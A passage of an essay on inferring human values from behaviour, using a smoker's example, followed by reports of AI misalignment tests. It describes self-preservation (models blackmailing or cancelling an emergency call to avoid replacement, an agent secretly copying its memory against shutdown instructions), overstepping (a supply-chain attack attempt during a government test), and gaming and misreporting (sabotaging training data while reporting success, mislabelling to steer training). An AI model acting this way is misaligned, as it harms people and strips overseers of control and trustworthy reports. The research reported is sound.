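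Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They describe a person with two parts. The reward function R is what the person wants, and the planner p is whatever turns those wants into actions, including all the person's biases. Together they produce the policy π, which is what the person would do in every situation:

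p(R) = π

The machine can observe only π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume, in the machine's favour, that it knows π perfectly, so further watching would teach it nothing. The four pairs of R and p below all produce Nora's behaviour. In each, the alternative action (not buying, or keeping the pack) has a reward of 0.

| Explanation | Reward for buying in the evening | Reward for binning the pack in the morning | How she chooses | How to help her |
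|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora always does what is best for her | 1 | 1 | Takes the higher reward | Bring cigarettes every evening and bin them every morning |
| Nora always does what is worst for her | −1 | −1 | Takes the lower reward | Stop her buying, and stop her binning the pack |
| Nora wants nothing and acts from habit | 0 | 0 | Does the same thing whatever the rewards | Nothing helps or harms her |
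| Nora wants to quit but gives in to craving | −1 | 1 | Takes the higher reward in the morning, but not in the evening | Help her get past the kiosk |

All four explanations predict exactly the same purchases for the rest of Nora's life, so her behaviour cannot show which is right, though nearly everyone would pick the last. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the rewards, as the one in the habit explanation does.

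Suppose the machine doesn't know which explanation is right and must decide whether to buy the cigarettes, and Nora loses 1 if it decides wrongly. If it always buys or never buys, she may lose the full 1. If it tosses a coin, she loses one half on average whichever explanation is right, and no policy has a better worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that a machine knowing nothing about the true goal always risks at least half of the greatest possible loss.

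When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this rule doesn't work for telling human mistakes from human values. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it.

1. Any correct explanation of Nora, however subtle, contains enough information to work out her behaviour, since we can apply p to R.
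2. Once we have her behaviour, a few extra lines of code turn it into one of the odd explanations. For example, "reward 1 for whatever she does, and she takes the higher reward".
3. So the odd explanations are never more than a few lines longer than the simplest explanation there is.
4. The sensible explanation is probably much longer, because it has to include the details of her irrationality, such as how strong the craving is at six o'clock and how much a bad day at work adds to it.

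Step 4 is a conjecture supported by examples. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human bias would need thousands of facts like this.

The result doesn't depend entirely on the conjecture. If we reverse the sign of every reward in the sensible explanation and also reverse the planner, the changes cancel out, and the new explanation is about as simple as the old one. A machine that judges explanations by simplicity therefore can't tell Nora's goals from their exact opposite. Someone could invent a programming language that expresses the sensible explanation in a single character, but they would first have to know which explanation is sensible.

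### What extra assumptions can do

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the machine needs what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which goals people are likely to have and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. The machine can't learn these from watching behaviour alone. People evidently share many of them, since Nora's friends would agree about what she wants.

The most common assumption in practice is that people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, and that they make them less often when more is at stake. The simplest version uses the formula that turns a language model's scores into probabilities, with the temperature set to 1 and the options' utilities in place of the scores.

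Suppose Nora resists cigarettes on one evening in ten and buys them on the other nine. The formula gives 0.9 only if buying is worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more to her than not buying. The machine therefore infers that she wants to smoke, and another year of the same behavior would strengthen that inference. The formula's assumption works for random slips, such as pressing the wrong button, but a craving pushes her toward buying every night.

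Owain Evans and colleagues instead assumed a particular bias and inferred people's goals and the size of the bias together. One such bias is hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to care much less about anything that isn't immediate. Suppose a reward D days away feels to Nora like its true value divided by 1 + 2D. Smoking gives her a reward worth 5 in the evening, and not smoking gives her one worth 12 a day later.

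- In the evening, smoking feels worth 5 and not smoking feels worth 12/3 = 4, so she buys.
- That morning, with the evening half a day away, smoking feels worth 5/2 = 2.5 and not smoking feels worth 12/4 = 3, so she bins the pack.

A single assumption now explains both habits, and if we remove the discounting, Nora wants to quit by 12 to 5. But removing it means deciding that it is a mistake. Nora may really care less about tomorrow, which would make the discounting one of her values, and she would behave the same way in either case.

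Looking at how a person reaches a decision can help show what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob is betting with great confidence. She stays in. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has those cards. If we could see that she based her decision only on the cards, we would know she was after the money. We could check this in a computer program if we were sure what each variable stood for, but we can't yet check it in a brain.

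Developers face the same problem when they train language models on people's ratings of answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A tired or hurried rater may prefer the worse answer. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes estimating how rational a rater is likely to be on each question and giving less weight to doubtful ratings, though somebody still has to decide what counts as doubtful.

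Language models may already have many of the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say we need, because human writing is full of people explaining one another's behaviour. Two options usually differ in many ways, most of which have nothing to do with why someone chose one of them. The experiments in *From Weights to Words* (2026) indicate that language models asked to explain a choice in words reliably pick out a reasonable motive. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about behaviour alone. But models also infer motives that aren't there. In Yechiam and Tarabeih's experiment, the models took a preference for 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas as a liking for Tenits.

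### What language models assume about people

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) describe tests from 2024 in which they asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, what a person would choose when offered two gambles, such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $10. They used 9,831 problems from a collection of people's actual choices, each answered by at least 15 people.

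When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with the option that pays more on average. (A correlation of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is none.) People's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that option. GPT-4o's predictions correlated with the real choices at 0.61, so they captured something about people, but they greatly overstated how much people calculate. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its predictions came closer to what humans had done.

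The researchers also tested the models on the inverse problem. They showed the models 47 choices that a person had made between groups of sweets, and asked which choices were better evidence that the person liked a particular sweet. For example, someone who picks it over two others probably likes it more than someone who had no other option. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking, which had a correlation of 0.98 with that of an ideal reasoner who assumes that others choose sensibly.

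People therefore also assume that others mean to do what they do, which may be why a model that assumes this seems perceptive to us. But if Nora and her assistant both assume it, neither will easily notice the exceptions. A model would surely know about smoking, which is a famous case, so less familiar mistakes are the greater worry.

Later studies have found a similar tilt. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) covers experiments in which people and models forecast demand from past sales. When demand was stable, the best forecast ignored each random jump, but people moved their forecasts by 59 percent of the jump. The models overreacted too, but less. In *Strategizing with AI* (2025), models played a game in which everyone names a number and whoever comes closest to some fraction of the average wins. If the fraction is two thirds and the others average 45, the winning number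 is 30. A player who expects the others to have thought hard will go much lower and lose. Most of the models chose lower numbers than people do, and HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* attributes their losses to expecting too much logic from their opponents. The models' own reasoning was imperfect too, since none of them found the unbeatable strategy in the two-player version.

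Training on human data reduces the error. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, by rewarding it for accurately guessing what share of people had chosen each gamble. Its typical error was about 12 percentage points on 1,462 problems it hadn't seen. The typical error was 40 points or more for the models that reasoned step by step in Liu and colleagues' test, though part of the gap arises because those models gave an all-or-nothing prediction for each problem. So language models can learn how people choose between gambles, but they don't predict those choices reliably unless they are trained to.

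Newer models aren't automatically better at predicting people's biased decisions. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026), 1,648 people made six decisions in a chat with a computer program, and models then predicted each person's answers. The GPT-4 family did better than the newer GPT-5. People also showed stronger biases when the chat beforehand had been mentally demanding. To allow for someone's mistakes, a machine therefore needs information about that person's recent mental load, as well as about the mistakes people make in general.

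### Obey the choice, obey the wish, or ask

Nora's assistant could buy what she buys, do what she says she wants, or ask her. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the first two approaches in a study of 267 American adults. Each person made 13 choices between lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI agent choosing on their behalf. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received the choices and another received the instructions, and both predicted the person's choices in 13 new problems.

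The copy that had seen the choices was right 74 percent of the time, and the copy that had read the instructions 71 percent. Two past choices were enough to match the written instructions. Instructions written by an AI that had faced the same problems did about as well as the choices, so the trouble was mostly that people found their own preferences hard to put into words. The gap between the two copies was largest for people who often chose as in the Allais paradox. Choices worked better for about half the participants and instructions for about a quarter. People could not tell which group they were in, and they did no better than chance when they had to pick one of the two copies.

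However, Ellis and Huang scored each agent by whether it matched what the person chose next, so an agent that bought Nora cigarettes every evening would get full marks. In her case, the test assumes that her choices reflect her values, which is the question at issue.

We can compare the three policies by their value to her. Suppose the assistant estimates a 70 percent chance that she really wants to quit and a 30 percent chance that she only says so to please her friends. Giving her what she really wants is worth 10, giving her the opposite is worth −10, and asking a question subtracts 1 because it annoys her.

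| Policy | Expected value to Nora |
|---|---|
| Obey her choice and buy | 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4 |
| Obey her stated wish and don't buy | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 |
| Ask, if her answer is right 95 percent of the time | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 − 1 = 8 |
| Ask, if her answer is right 60 percent of the time | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 1 |

Asking is the best policy if she answers thoughtfully, but worse than taking her at her word if she answers in the middle of a craving. The assistant should therefore ask in the morning. But choosing that time gives more weight to Nora's decision to throw the pack away than to her decision to buy it, and the 70 percent figure was an assumption. Even calm answers can depend on how the questions are asked. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people describe their values differently when the order of the questions changes.

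### Russell's uncertain machines

Wright and Sparks set out Russell's argument that machines should never be sure what we want. In what he calls the standard model of AI, people give a machine a fixed objective and it optimises for it. This fails as King Midas's wish did, because nobody can list everything they care about. A machine that pursues our objectives but knows it is uncertain about them has a reason to ask before it acts and to let us switch it off.

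Suppose Nora's assistant is considering booking her a week at a stop-smoking clinic. It estimates a 60 percent chance that the booking is worth 10 to her and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −10.

- If it books without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it drops the idea, the value is 0.
- If it proposes the booking and lets Nora veto it, and she always decides correctly, the bad bookings never happen and the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

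A veto works like a small off switch. The assistant has reason to let her keep it because her decision gives it information it lacks. The coffee robot that blocks its owner's way has no such reason because it is certain about its goal.

The argument weakens if Nora makes mistakes. If she decides wrongly with probability e, the veto is worth 6 − 10e, and the assistant does better by booking without asking when e is above 0.4. This threshold falls as the assistant learns about her. When it is 95 percent sure that the clinic is right for her, booking outright is worth 9 and the veto is worth 9.5 − 10e, so it should ask only if she errs less than 5 percent of the time. Smitha Milli, Russell and two colleagues argued in 2017 that a robot that serves people's preferences best should not blindly obey an irrational person. Armstrong and Mindermann call their own version, in which such a robot would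 "take control away from an irrational human", the darker side of that argument.

Here human irrationality does give a machine a reason to overrule people. The machine gives more weight to its own estimate of their values than to their decisions, though it isn't hostile to those values and may even be right about them. An assistant that had picked the wrong row of the table about Nora would therefore do great harm while judging that it was helping her.

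The assistant might also change her instead of overruling her. Suppose her choices score 6 out of a possible 10, measured by her own goals. If a drug or an operation could make her pursue those goals perfectly, the assistant would score 10 by using it, whether or not she agreed. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their mathematics does not yet account for mental integrity or self-determination. If the assistant also assigns a small probability to whatever she wants afterwards being her real goal, it may do better still by giving her a goal that is very easy to satisfy.

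One response to this paternalism is to count deciding for herself among the things Nora values. If that is worth 3 to her, the veto in the first case is worth 9 − 10e, and the assistant should respect it unless she errs more than 70 percent of the time. This helps a good deal, but a large enough benefit can still outweigh the 3. Many people would say that an adult's right to refuse a clinic isn't a quantity to be weighed against benefits.

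Wright and Sparks object instead that people can want things that aren't good. If Nora wanted to sell cigarettes to schoolchildren, a machine that had learned her wishes perfectly would help her do it. They also find the uncertainty in Russell's scheme ad hoc, and think it should come from the machine's own search for goals worth pursuing.

### Yudkowsky's better-informed selves

Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a very powerful machine should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. "Coherent" means that the machine should act where people's improved wishes agree and hold back where they don't. His simplest example is a person who wants a diamond and picks box A because they think it is there, when it is actually in box B. He argued that the machine should give them box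 B, because they would choose it if they knew where the diamond was.

The illustration works because the mistake is a plain false belief, like that of the gardener who sows by the moon. Nora's case is harder because she already knows what smoking does to her, so more information won't resolve it. To predict what a better Nora would want, the machine must know which of her present tendencies are defects to remove, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that it can't learn this from her behaviour alone. One way to supply the missing assumption is to follow Yudkowsky's phrase "the people they wish they were" and favour Nora's stated wish. But people's wishes about themselves can come from shame or fashion as well as from reflection.

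What the machine tells people first may also matter. After reading an argument about the Allais paradox, some people switched to the side it defended, though others kept their original view. If a person's improved wishes depend on the order of the arguments, there may be no single answer to what they would want, and whoever chose the order would partly choose the result. The proposal is also paternalistic in a way that is difficult to check. Nora can contradict an assistant that misquotes her, and Russell's machine at least has to deal with the actual Nora, but she can't easily contradict an assistant that appeals to what a wiser version of her would want.

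### Are values the same as preferences?

Inverse reinforcement learning, training on ratings and the arithmetic about Nora all treat what people value as a set of preferences. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues read 94 research papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in, often a choice between two answers. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to treating preferences as the basis for what people value, how we learn it and what a machine ought to do.

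Nora's craving and her hope of living to see her grandchildren both affect what she does, and a preference model represents each of them as a weight. The weights may predict her purchases well, but she endorses the hope and would gladly be rid of the craving. A machine needs that distinction to separate her mistakes from her values, and a list of her choices doesn't contain it. A value can also require different choices in different settings. Quanta Magazine gives the example of truthfulness, which we want from an assistant but expect it to temper to protect someone's privacy or avoid an insult. Two people who both value truthfulness may choose opposite answers in a rating task.

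We can at least collect preferences, and defenders of relying on them can reply that Nora's wish to be rid of her craving is a preference about her other preferences. A machine could learn it if somebody asked her. But developers increasingly replace human raters with language models to save time and money, and Smart and colleagues think this trend could leave people fewer ways to contest the values that AI systems absorb. These models would have to guess what someone like Nora values, and in Liu and colleagues' experiments, models assumed that people's choices reflect what they really want.

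## What tests of AI models show about goals and harm

An assistant that misunderstands Nora may harm her by accident. But in some tests, some models take an action even when they have information showing that it would hurt someone. The cause could be a goal, pressure such as a threat to replace the model, the way it reasons, or inconsistency between runs. If logical reasoning makes machines harmful, models that reason carefully should cause harm whatever their goals, but if goals are the cause, harm should mostly occur when a model's goal is at stake.

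### Blackmail at a fictional company

In June 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published experiments on 16 language models from several developers. The law professor Salib (2025), in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, describes them in detail. Each model worked as an email agent at an invented company. The best-known scenario went like this:

1. The instructions gave the model a harmless goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness.
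2. The model read the company's email and learned that an executive called Kyle planned to shut it down and replace it.
3. Another email revealed that Kyle was having an affair.
4. In some versions, further emails showed that colleagues had tried to change Kyle's mind and failed.

Many models threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle cancelled the replacement. In another scenario, the company's new direction conflicted with the model's goal, and an apparent competitor wrote to ask for confidential plans. The researchers tested the goal conflict and the threat of replacement separately and together.

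| Goal conflict | Threat of replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Five leading models, each from a different company, chose blackmail in 79 to 96 percent of runs |
| Yes | No | All 16 models leaked the plans at least sometimes, from 4 percent of runs (Claude Sonnet 3.7) to 99 or 100 percent (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Google's Gemini models) |
| No | Yes | High rates of harmful conduct, even when the replacement had the same goals |
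| No | No | No blackmail, and one leak, by one model in one run out of a hundred |

The leaks that happened without any threat are the best evidence here for the goals claim. The researchers had made clear to the models that refusing would bring no punishment and that leaking would not improve their standing, so a leak served only the goal. But a conflicting goal wasn't enough to make every model leak. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4.1 faced the same situation, and one hardly ever leaked while the other almost always did. The instructions didn't specify how much the goal mattered compared with the company's trust, and the two models evidently weighed them differently.

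Harm without a goal conflict is harder to explain. A robot whose only goal is that its owner gets coffee has little reason to resist being replaced by an equally good robot. In one run, Claude Opus 4 wrote that it couldn't verify the claim about its replacement's priorities, so it may still have been protecting its goal. It may also have valued its own survival, or written what fit the test's fictional story.

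In the most extreme scenario, Kyle gets stuck in a server room that is running out of oxygen, and the model can cancel the automatic call for help. On average, the models cancelled it in about 60 percent of runs. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94 percent and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in none. In one run, DeepSeek-R1 reasoned that cancelling the call was severe but guaranteed that it would keep operating. Sonnet 3.7 could have drawn the same valid inference, but presumably gave more weight to Kyle's life.

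Pressure seems to matter as well as goals. Anthropic later examined the internal activity of an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during a similar test. According to Blockport's *Anthropic probed Claude AI that planned blackmail, cheated*, the researchers found a pattern they labelled "desperation", which rose under pressure and made blackmail and cheating more likely. The label doesn't mean that the model feels anything, but the pattern has little in common with the cold logic described in the clash claim.

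Fortune (2025) described the experiments as designed to leave the models few options. Salib agrees that many of the models would probably have tried persuasion first if the emails hadn't ruled it out. The percentages therefore measure how often a model causes harm when its only alternative is to give up its goal. They don't measure how often an AI agent in a real office would face that choice.

### Removing the blackmail by training

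Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test, whereas the earlier Opus 4 did so in up to 96 percent of runs.

Anthropic considered two explanations for the earlier behaviour. Later training might have rewarded misconduct by mistake, or the model might have learned the behaviour from its initial training text and later training had failed to remove it. Anthropic now thinks the second explanation is largely right. Its safety training had consisted mostly of conversations, with no examples of a model using tools to act for itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) attributes the behaviour to science fiction in particular. If that is correct, the films and novels that make the clash claim feel natural also contributed to the model's behaviour.

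Attempts to fix the problem provide some evidence about its cause. Anthropic trained a model on examples in which it could have advanced its goal by doing harm but didn't. These examples closely resembled the test, yet the rate of misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 percent. Training on the same answers, rewritten to also discuss the values involved, reduced the rate to 3 percent.

The researchers then trained the model on conversations in which a user, rather than the model, faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. This worked as well as the earlier training with one twenty-eighth of the material. In another experiment, training on documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, combined with stories about AI systems behaving admirably, cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent.

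None of these methods made the model less rational, and the most effective ones had it reason more about what matters and why. We would expect this if the goals claim is right. However, the instructions still gave the model the same goal, so the training must have changed how the model weighed that goal against other things.

A model can do well on a test that resembles its training and still misbehave elsewhere. After training on scenarios like those in a blackmail test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in very different situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models did. Anthropic says its methods can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

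### Weighing a goal against a harm

If models weigh goals against harms, we should be able to measure the weights. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, tried to do this with one open model, Qwen2.5-32B. They wrote 14 goals, from finishing a routine weekly report on time to preventing a hundred deaths, and 18 harms, from delaying non-urgent help by ten minutes to cancelling an ambulance and leaving someone to die. They paired every goal with every harm, making 252 conflicts in which the model could either cause the harm or fail at the goal.

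They first asked the model to compare goals only with goals and harms only with harms. From these answers they gave each goal a score for importance and each harm a score for severity. Then they tested whether a simple sum of the scores predicted the model's choices in the conflicts:

leaning towards harm = a + b × importance − c × severity

The numbers a, b and c are the same for every conflict. The leaning is the gap between the model's scores for the two options, so the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities converts it into a chance of harm. If the model's leaning is −1 and we replace its goal with one important enough to add 2, the leaning becomes +1 and the chance of harm rises from 27 to 73 percent. If the harm is so severe that the leaning starts at −4, the same change of goal raises it to −2, and the chance rises only from 2 to 12 percent.

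This formula explained about 56 percent of the variation in conflicts that the researchers had kept out of the calculation. The importance of the goal alone explained 23 percent, and the severity of the harm alone explained 30 percent. So changing either the goal or the harm changed the model's behavior in a predictable direction.

Trading a goal against a harm isn't wrong in itself. Most people would send a false message about a ten-minute fault in a minor service if that would prevent a hundred deaths. A model should worry us if it gives too much weight to its own continued operation or too little to the people it would harm.

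The way the model encountered the conflict also mattered. Jaipersaud and Creager turned 94 of the conflicts into fictional scenes and gave the model different ways to respond.

| Presentation | Harmful choice or action |
|---|---|
| A one-page scene, and the model picks one of two labels | 38% |
| The same scene, and the model describes its next step | 48% |
| The same scene, and the model uses a software tool | 74% |
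| A simulated mailbox, and the prompt says that only the harmful action will save the goal | 45% |
| The same mailbox, but the model must work out which action will save the goal | 25% |
| The same mailbox, but the model must also find the relevant messages | 3% |

The last figure is less reassuring than it looks, because in 84 percent of those runs the model neither caused the harm nor refused to. Of the runs that ended in one or the other, about one in six was harmful. The model mostly failed to find the dilemma, so a model that read email better would face it more often. Whether it caused harm would then depend more on how it weighed its goals against that harm.

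The study covers one fairly old model, so the figures may not apply to others. Its formula also left nearly half the variation unexplained.

### Threats without a deadline

The blackmail scenario is melodramatic, with an affair, an imminent shutdown and no other way out. *AM-BENCH* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 35 less dramatic scenarios and uses the "fraud triangle" from criminology, which explains fraud by a pressure to commit it, an opportunity, and a justification the fraudster can accept.

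The researchers put pressure on the agent by threatening things that an agent with almost any goal might need, following the theory of common means. The agent might learn that someone planned to shut it down, change its goal, limit its reasoning, take away its tools or reduce its resources. Each of these five threats appeared once in each of seven industries, including finance, law and healthcare. The agent had two or three routine tasks with no stated deadline. While doing them, it came across the threat and a chance to do something improper about it.

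The researchers ran each scenario 25 times with each of ten models and used another model to judge the results. Almost every family of models sometimes misbehaved. The highest and lowest rates differed by 62 percentage points. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved most often, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never did. All ten models faced the same threats, so the threats alone can't explain the difference.

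Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the models' written reasoning mentioned the threat, the opportunity, and the fact that using the opportunity would be wrong, and whether it justified the final decision. Some models did harm without showing that they understood all of this. A model that does harm despite understanding everything has a problem with its values, while one that never notices the wrong may just reason poorly. However, written reasoning can leave out things that influenced the answer.

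### When models object to their instructions

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in four new kinds of scenario. In several of these, the models came into conflict with their users over goals that nobody had given them.

In one scenario, a model works for an AI company that plans to train another model in a way that may remove its ability to withdraw consent. The first model has objected, and the project leader has overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. In one run it replaced the approved training data with zeros and reported that everything had gone well. When Lynch and colleagues tested eleven other models, they found only one covert intervention in 220 runs, by Kimi K2.6. Openly blocking or changing the work without permission was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for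 example, did so in 13 of 20 runs.

Another experiment varied a model's reasons for acting more precisely. A model had to judge whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. The records showed a Claude model refusing to help with mass surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI systems, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". The researchers changed only what they said would happen to the labels:

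- **If developers would use "non-compliant" examples to train future models out of such behaviour,** Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 86 percent of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 74 percent.
- **If they would use "compliant" examples that way instead,** the figures fell to 17 and 3 percent.

The records, the question and the right answer were the same in both cases, so the models were choosing labels partly for their effect on later training. They often wrote this in their reasoning. Models from other companies gave the wrong label far less often. In the first case, those that Lynch and colleagues report on did so between 1 and 14 percent of the time. But the researchers had selected records on topics that Claude models care about, and didn't search as hard for topics that might lead the other models to give the wrong label.

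Many of the Claude models declined to label when given that option, but some still chose the wrong label, as Sonnet 4.6 did in 27 percent of cases. Stricter instructions about what counted as compliance also reduced wrong labels, partly because several models then refused to give any label.

This conflict over goals differs from the paperclip maximiser's. Many people would share the models' objection to mass surveillance. The models came into conflict with their operators because they held some recognisably human values and acted on them dishonestly. According to the clash claim, machines would reject such values as irrational.

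Better reasoning helped in some scenarios and not in others. In the third scenario, the founder of a failing company asks an agent to help hide a $35,000 payment to himself. GPT-5.5 tampered with the company's records in 13 of 20 runs. In one run it noticed that the figures were misleading and refused to send them to investors. In another it acted without permission, sending information from the founder's laptop to a lawyer and warning the investors. Lynch and colleagues found that models mostly assisted wrongdoing when they hadn't noticed the harm, and mostly acted without permission when they had. A more perceptive model would therefore assist wrongdoing less often, but its values would determine whether it refused openly or acted behind its user's back.

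The theory of common means also predicts that agents will try to survive, and Lynch and colleagues saw some of this behavior. They told an agent running on Gemini to comply gracefully if its operator shut it down. The agent copied its memory to a public site, and when the operator asked it to delete the copy, it made another in secret.

### Does reinforcement learning teach models to seek power?

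Training a model to imitate text gives it no obvious reason to seek resources or avoid shutdown. But reinforcement learning rewards results, so we might expect it to teach models to value whatever helps achieve them. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested this on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, for example by running code, and rewards the correct ones.

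The study used OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released copies from different stages of its training. Each copy was given the same 76 tasks, which covered evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, deception and similar behaviour. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer contained reasoning of that kind.

| Stage of training | Answers with instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
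| After imitating example answers | 25% |
| After learning which of two answers people prefer | 38% |
| 200 steps into RLVR | 46% |
| 800 steps into RLVR | 22% |
| 1,375 steps into RLVR | 17% |
| End of training | 12% |

Someone who looked at the model only at step 200 would have concluded that reinforcement learning makes models seek power, but comparing only the first and last copies would have led them to the opposite conclusion. From the first copy to the last, 13 tasks stopped producing instrumental reasoning and 3 started. The rate of instrumental reasoning also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 36 to 22 percent, though the researchers compared only its first and last copies.

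The decline is more certain than the peak. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the same answers, it agreed with GPT-4o on 88 percent of them at the end of training but on only 55 percent at step 200, barely above the 50 percent expected from random guessing. The researchers also limited answers to 1,024 tokens. If later copies wrote longer reasoning, the limit may have cut off more of their answers before they stated a plan.

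This result counts against the idea that any training on rewards makes a model seek power, but it doesn't refute the argument about the coffee robot. A model that earns rewards for solving maths problems has no chance during training to stop anyone from switching it off, so it never learns that this would help. Training on long tasks, where staying on or gaining access improves the score, might have a different effect. The test tasks also measure what a model writes about power, which may differ from what it would do.

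### Wrong goals or a hot mess?

Much of the worry about AI assumes that a machine with a bad goal will pursue it steadily. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models' errors actually look like that. They divided errors into two parts. In this study, bias means consistent error, the distance between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance means inconsistent error, or how much the answers differ from one attempt to the next. (This statistical bias isn't the same thing as a human bias such as loss aversion.)

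Error = bias² + variance

Suppose someone wants a room at 20 degrees and tries three heating systems for four evenings each.

| System | Temperatures | Bias² | Variance | Average squared error | Share due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24, 24, 24, 24 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| B | 16, 24, 16, 24 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| C | 22, 26, 22, 26 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 20% |

System A behaves as if its goal were 24 degrees. System B misses by as much each evening but isn't aiming at any wrong temperature. Hägele and colleagues call the last column "error-incoherence". Their calculations mostly compare probabilities instead of temperatures, but the idea is the same.

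The researchers gave models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, and usually collected at least 30 answers to each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Longer attempts were less consistent even when the researchers compared attempts at the same question, so question difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern. These longer attempts were about as accurate on average as the shorter ones.

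As models in the Qwen3 family got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was somewhat unclear. Allowing models more reasoning, or combining several answers, reduced inconsistency. Hägele and colleagues think future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

That conclusion goes further than the measurements support, and a critic can object to it on three grounds. One is that variance's share of the error can rise while a model improves. If system C learned to produce 20, 22, 20 and 22 degrees, its bias² would fall from 16 to 1 and its variance from 4 to 1. Variance would then make up half of its error instead of a fifth, so the system would count as more "incoherent" even though both kinds of error had shrunk.

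Most of these tasks also don't involve competing goals. A model that gives five different wrong answers to a chemistry question is unreliable at chemistry, but we learn little from this about whether it would try to stop someone from replacing it.

An agent can also pursue one goal in many ways, as a strong chess player varies their play but tries to win every game. Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged the training project by several methods, including loading zeros, rewriting code and inventing the expected results. The runs would look inconsistent if compared line by line, but Gemini's purpose was the same throughout. To measure how consistent a model's goals are, researchers would have to compare the outcomes it brings about when circumstances and obstacles change.

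The hot mess theory fits some of the evidence. GPT-5.5 hid the founder's payment in some runs and exposed it in others, which seemed to depend on what it happened to notice. But inconsistency doesn't guarantee safety. A model that does serious harm in one run out of twenty is dangerous if a company runs it thousands of times a day.

### An attack outside the test

In July 2026, a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, affected people outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that it tests models' hacking abilities with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. Its technical paper, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, reports 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 attempts at two challenges. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means getting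 harmful code into software that the target relies on. It created an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to win over the maintainer of a real project. AISI knows of no resulting harm.

Pressure probably contributed to the models' behaviour. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had mistakenly set them tasks with no apparent solution, and thought this had pushed them towards more creative and transgressive methods. AISI also hadn't told the models to avoid manipulating people, because it assumed their training made this unnecessary.

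In October 2026 AISI published a further investigation of why Claude Mythos 5 had attacked. AISI said in the technical paper that Willison quotes that it was uncertain how far the model had recognised that it was acting against real people.

The model may have recognised this and not cared enough to stop, or it may have taken the maintainer for part of the test, which would be a mistake about the facts. Asking a model whether such an attack would be harmful wouldn't show which explanation is right, because its answer can differ from what it does during a task. The model that Jaipersaud and Creager tested chose harm about twice as often when using a tool as when picking a label.

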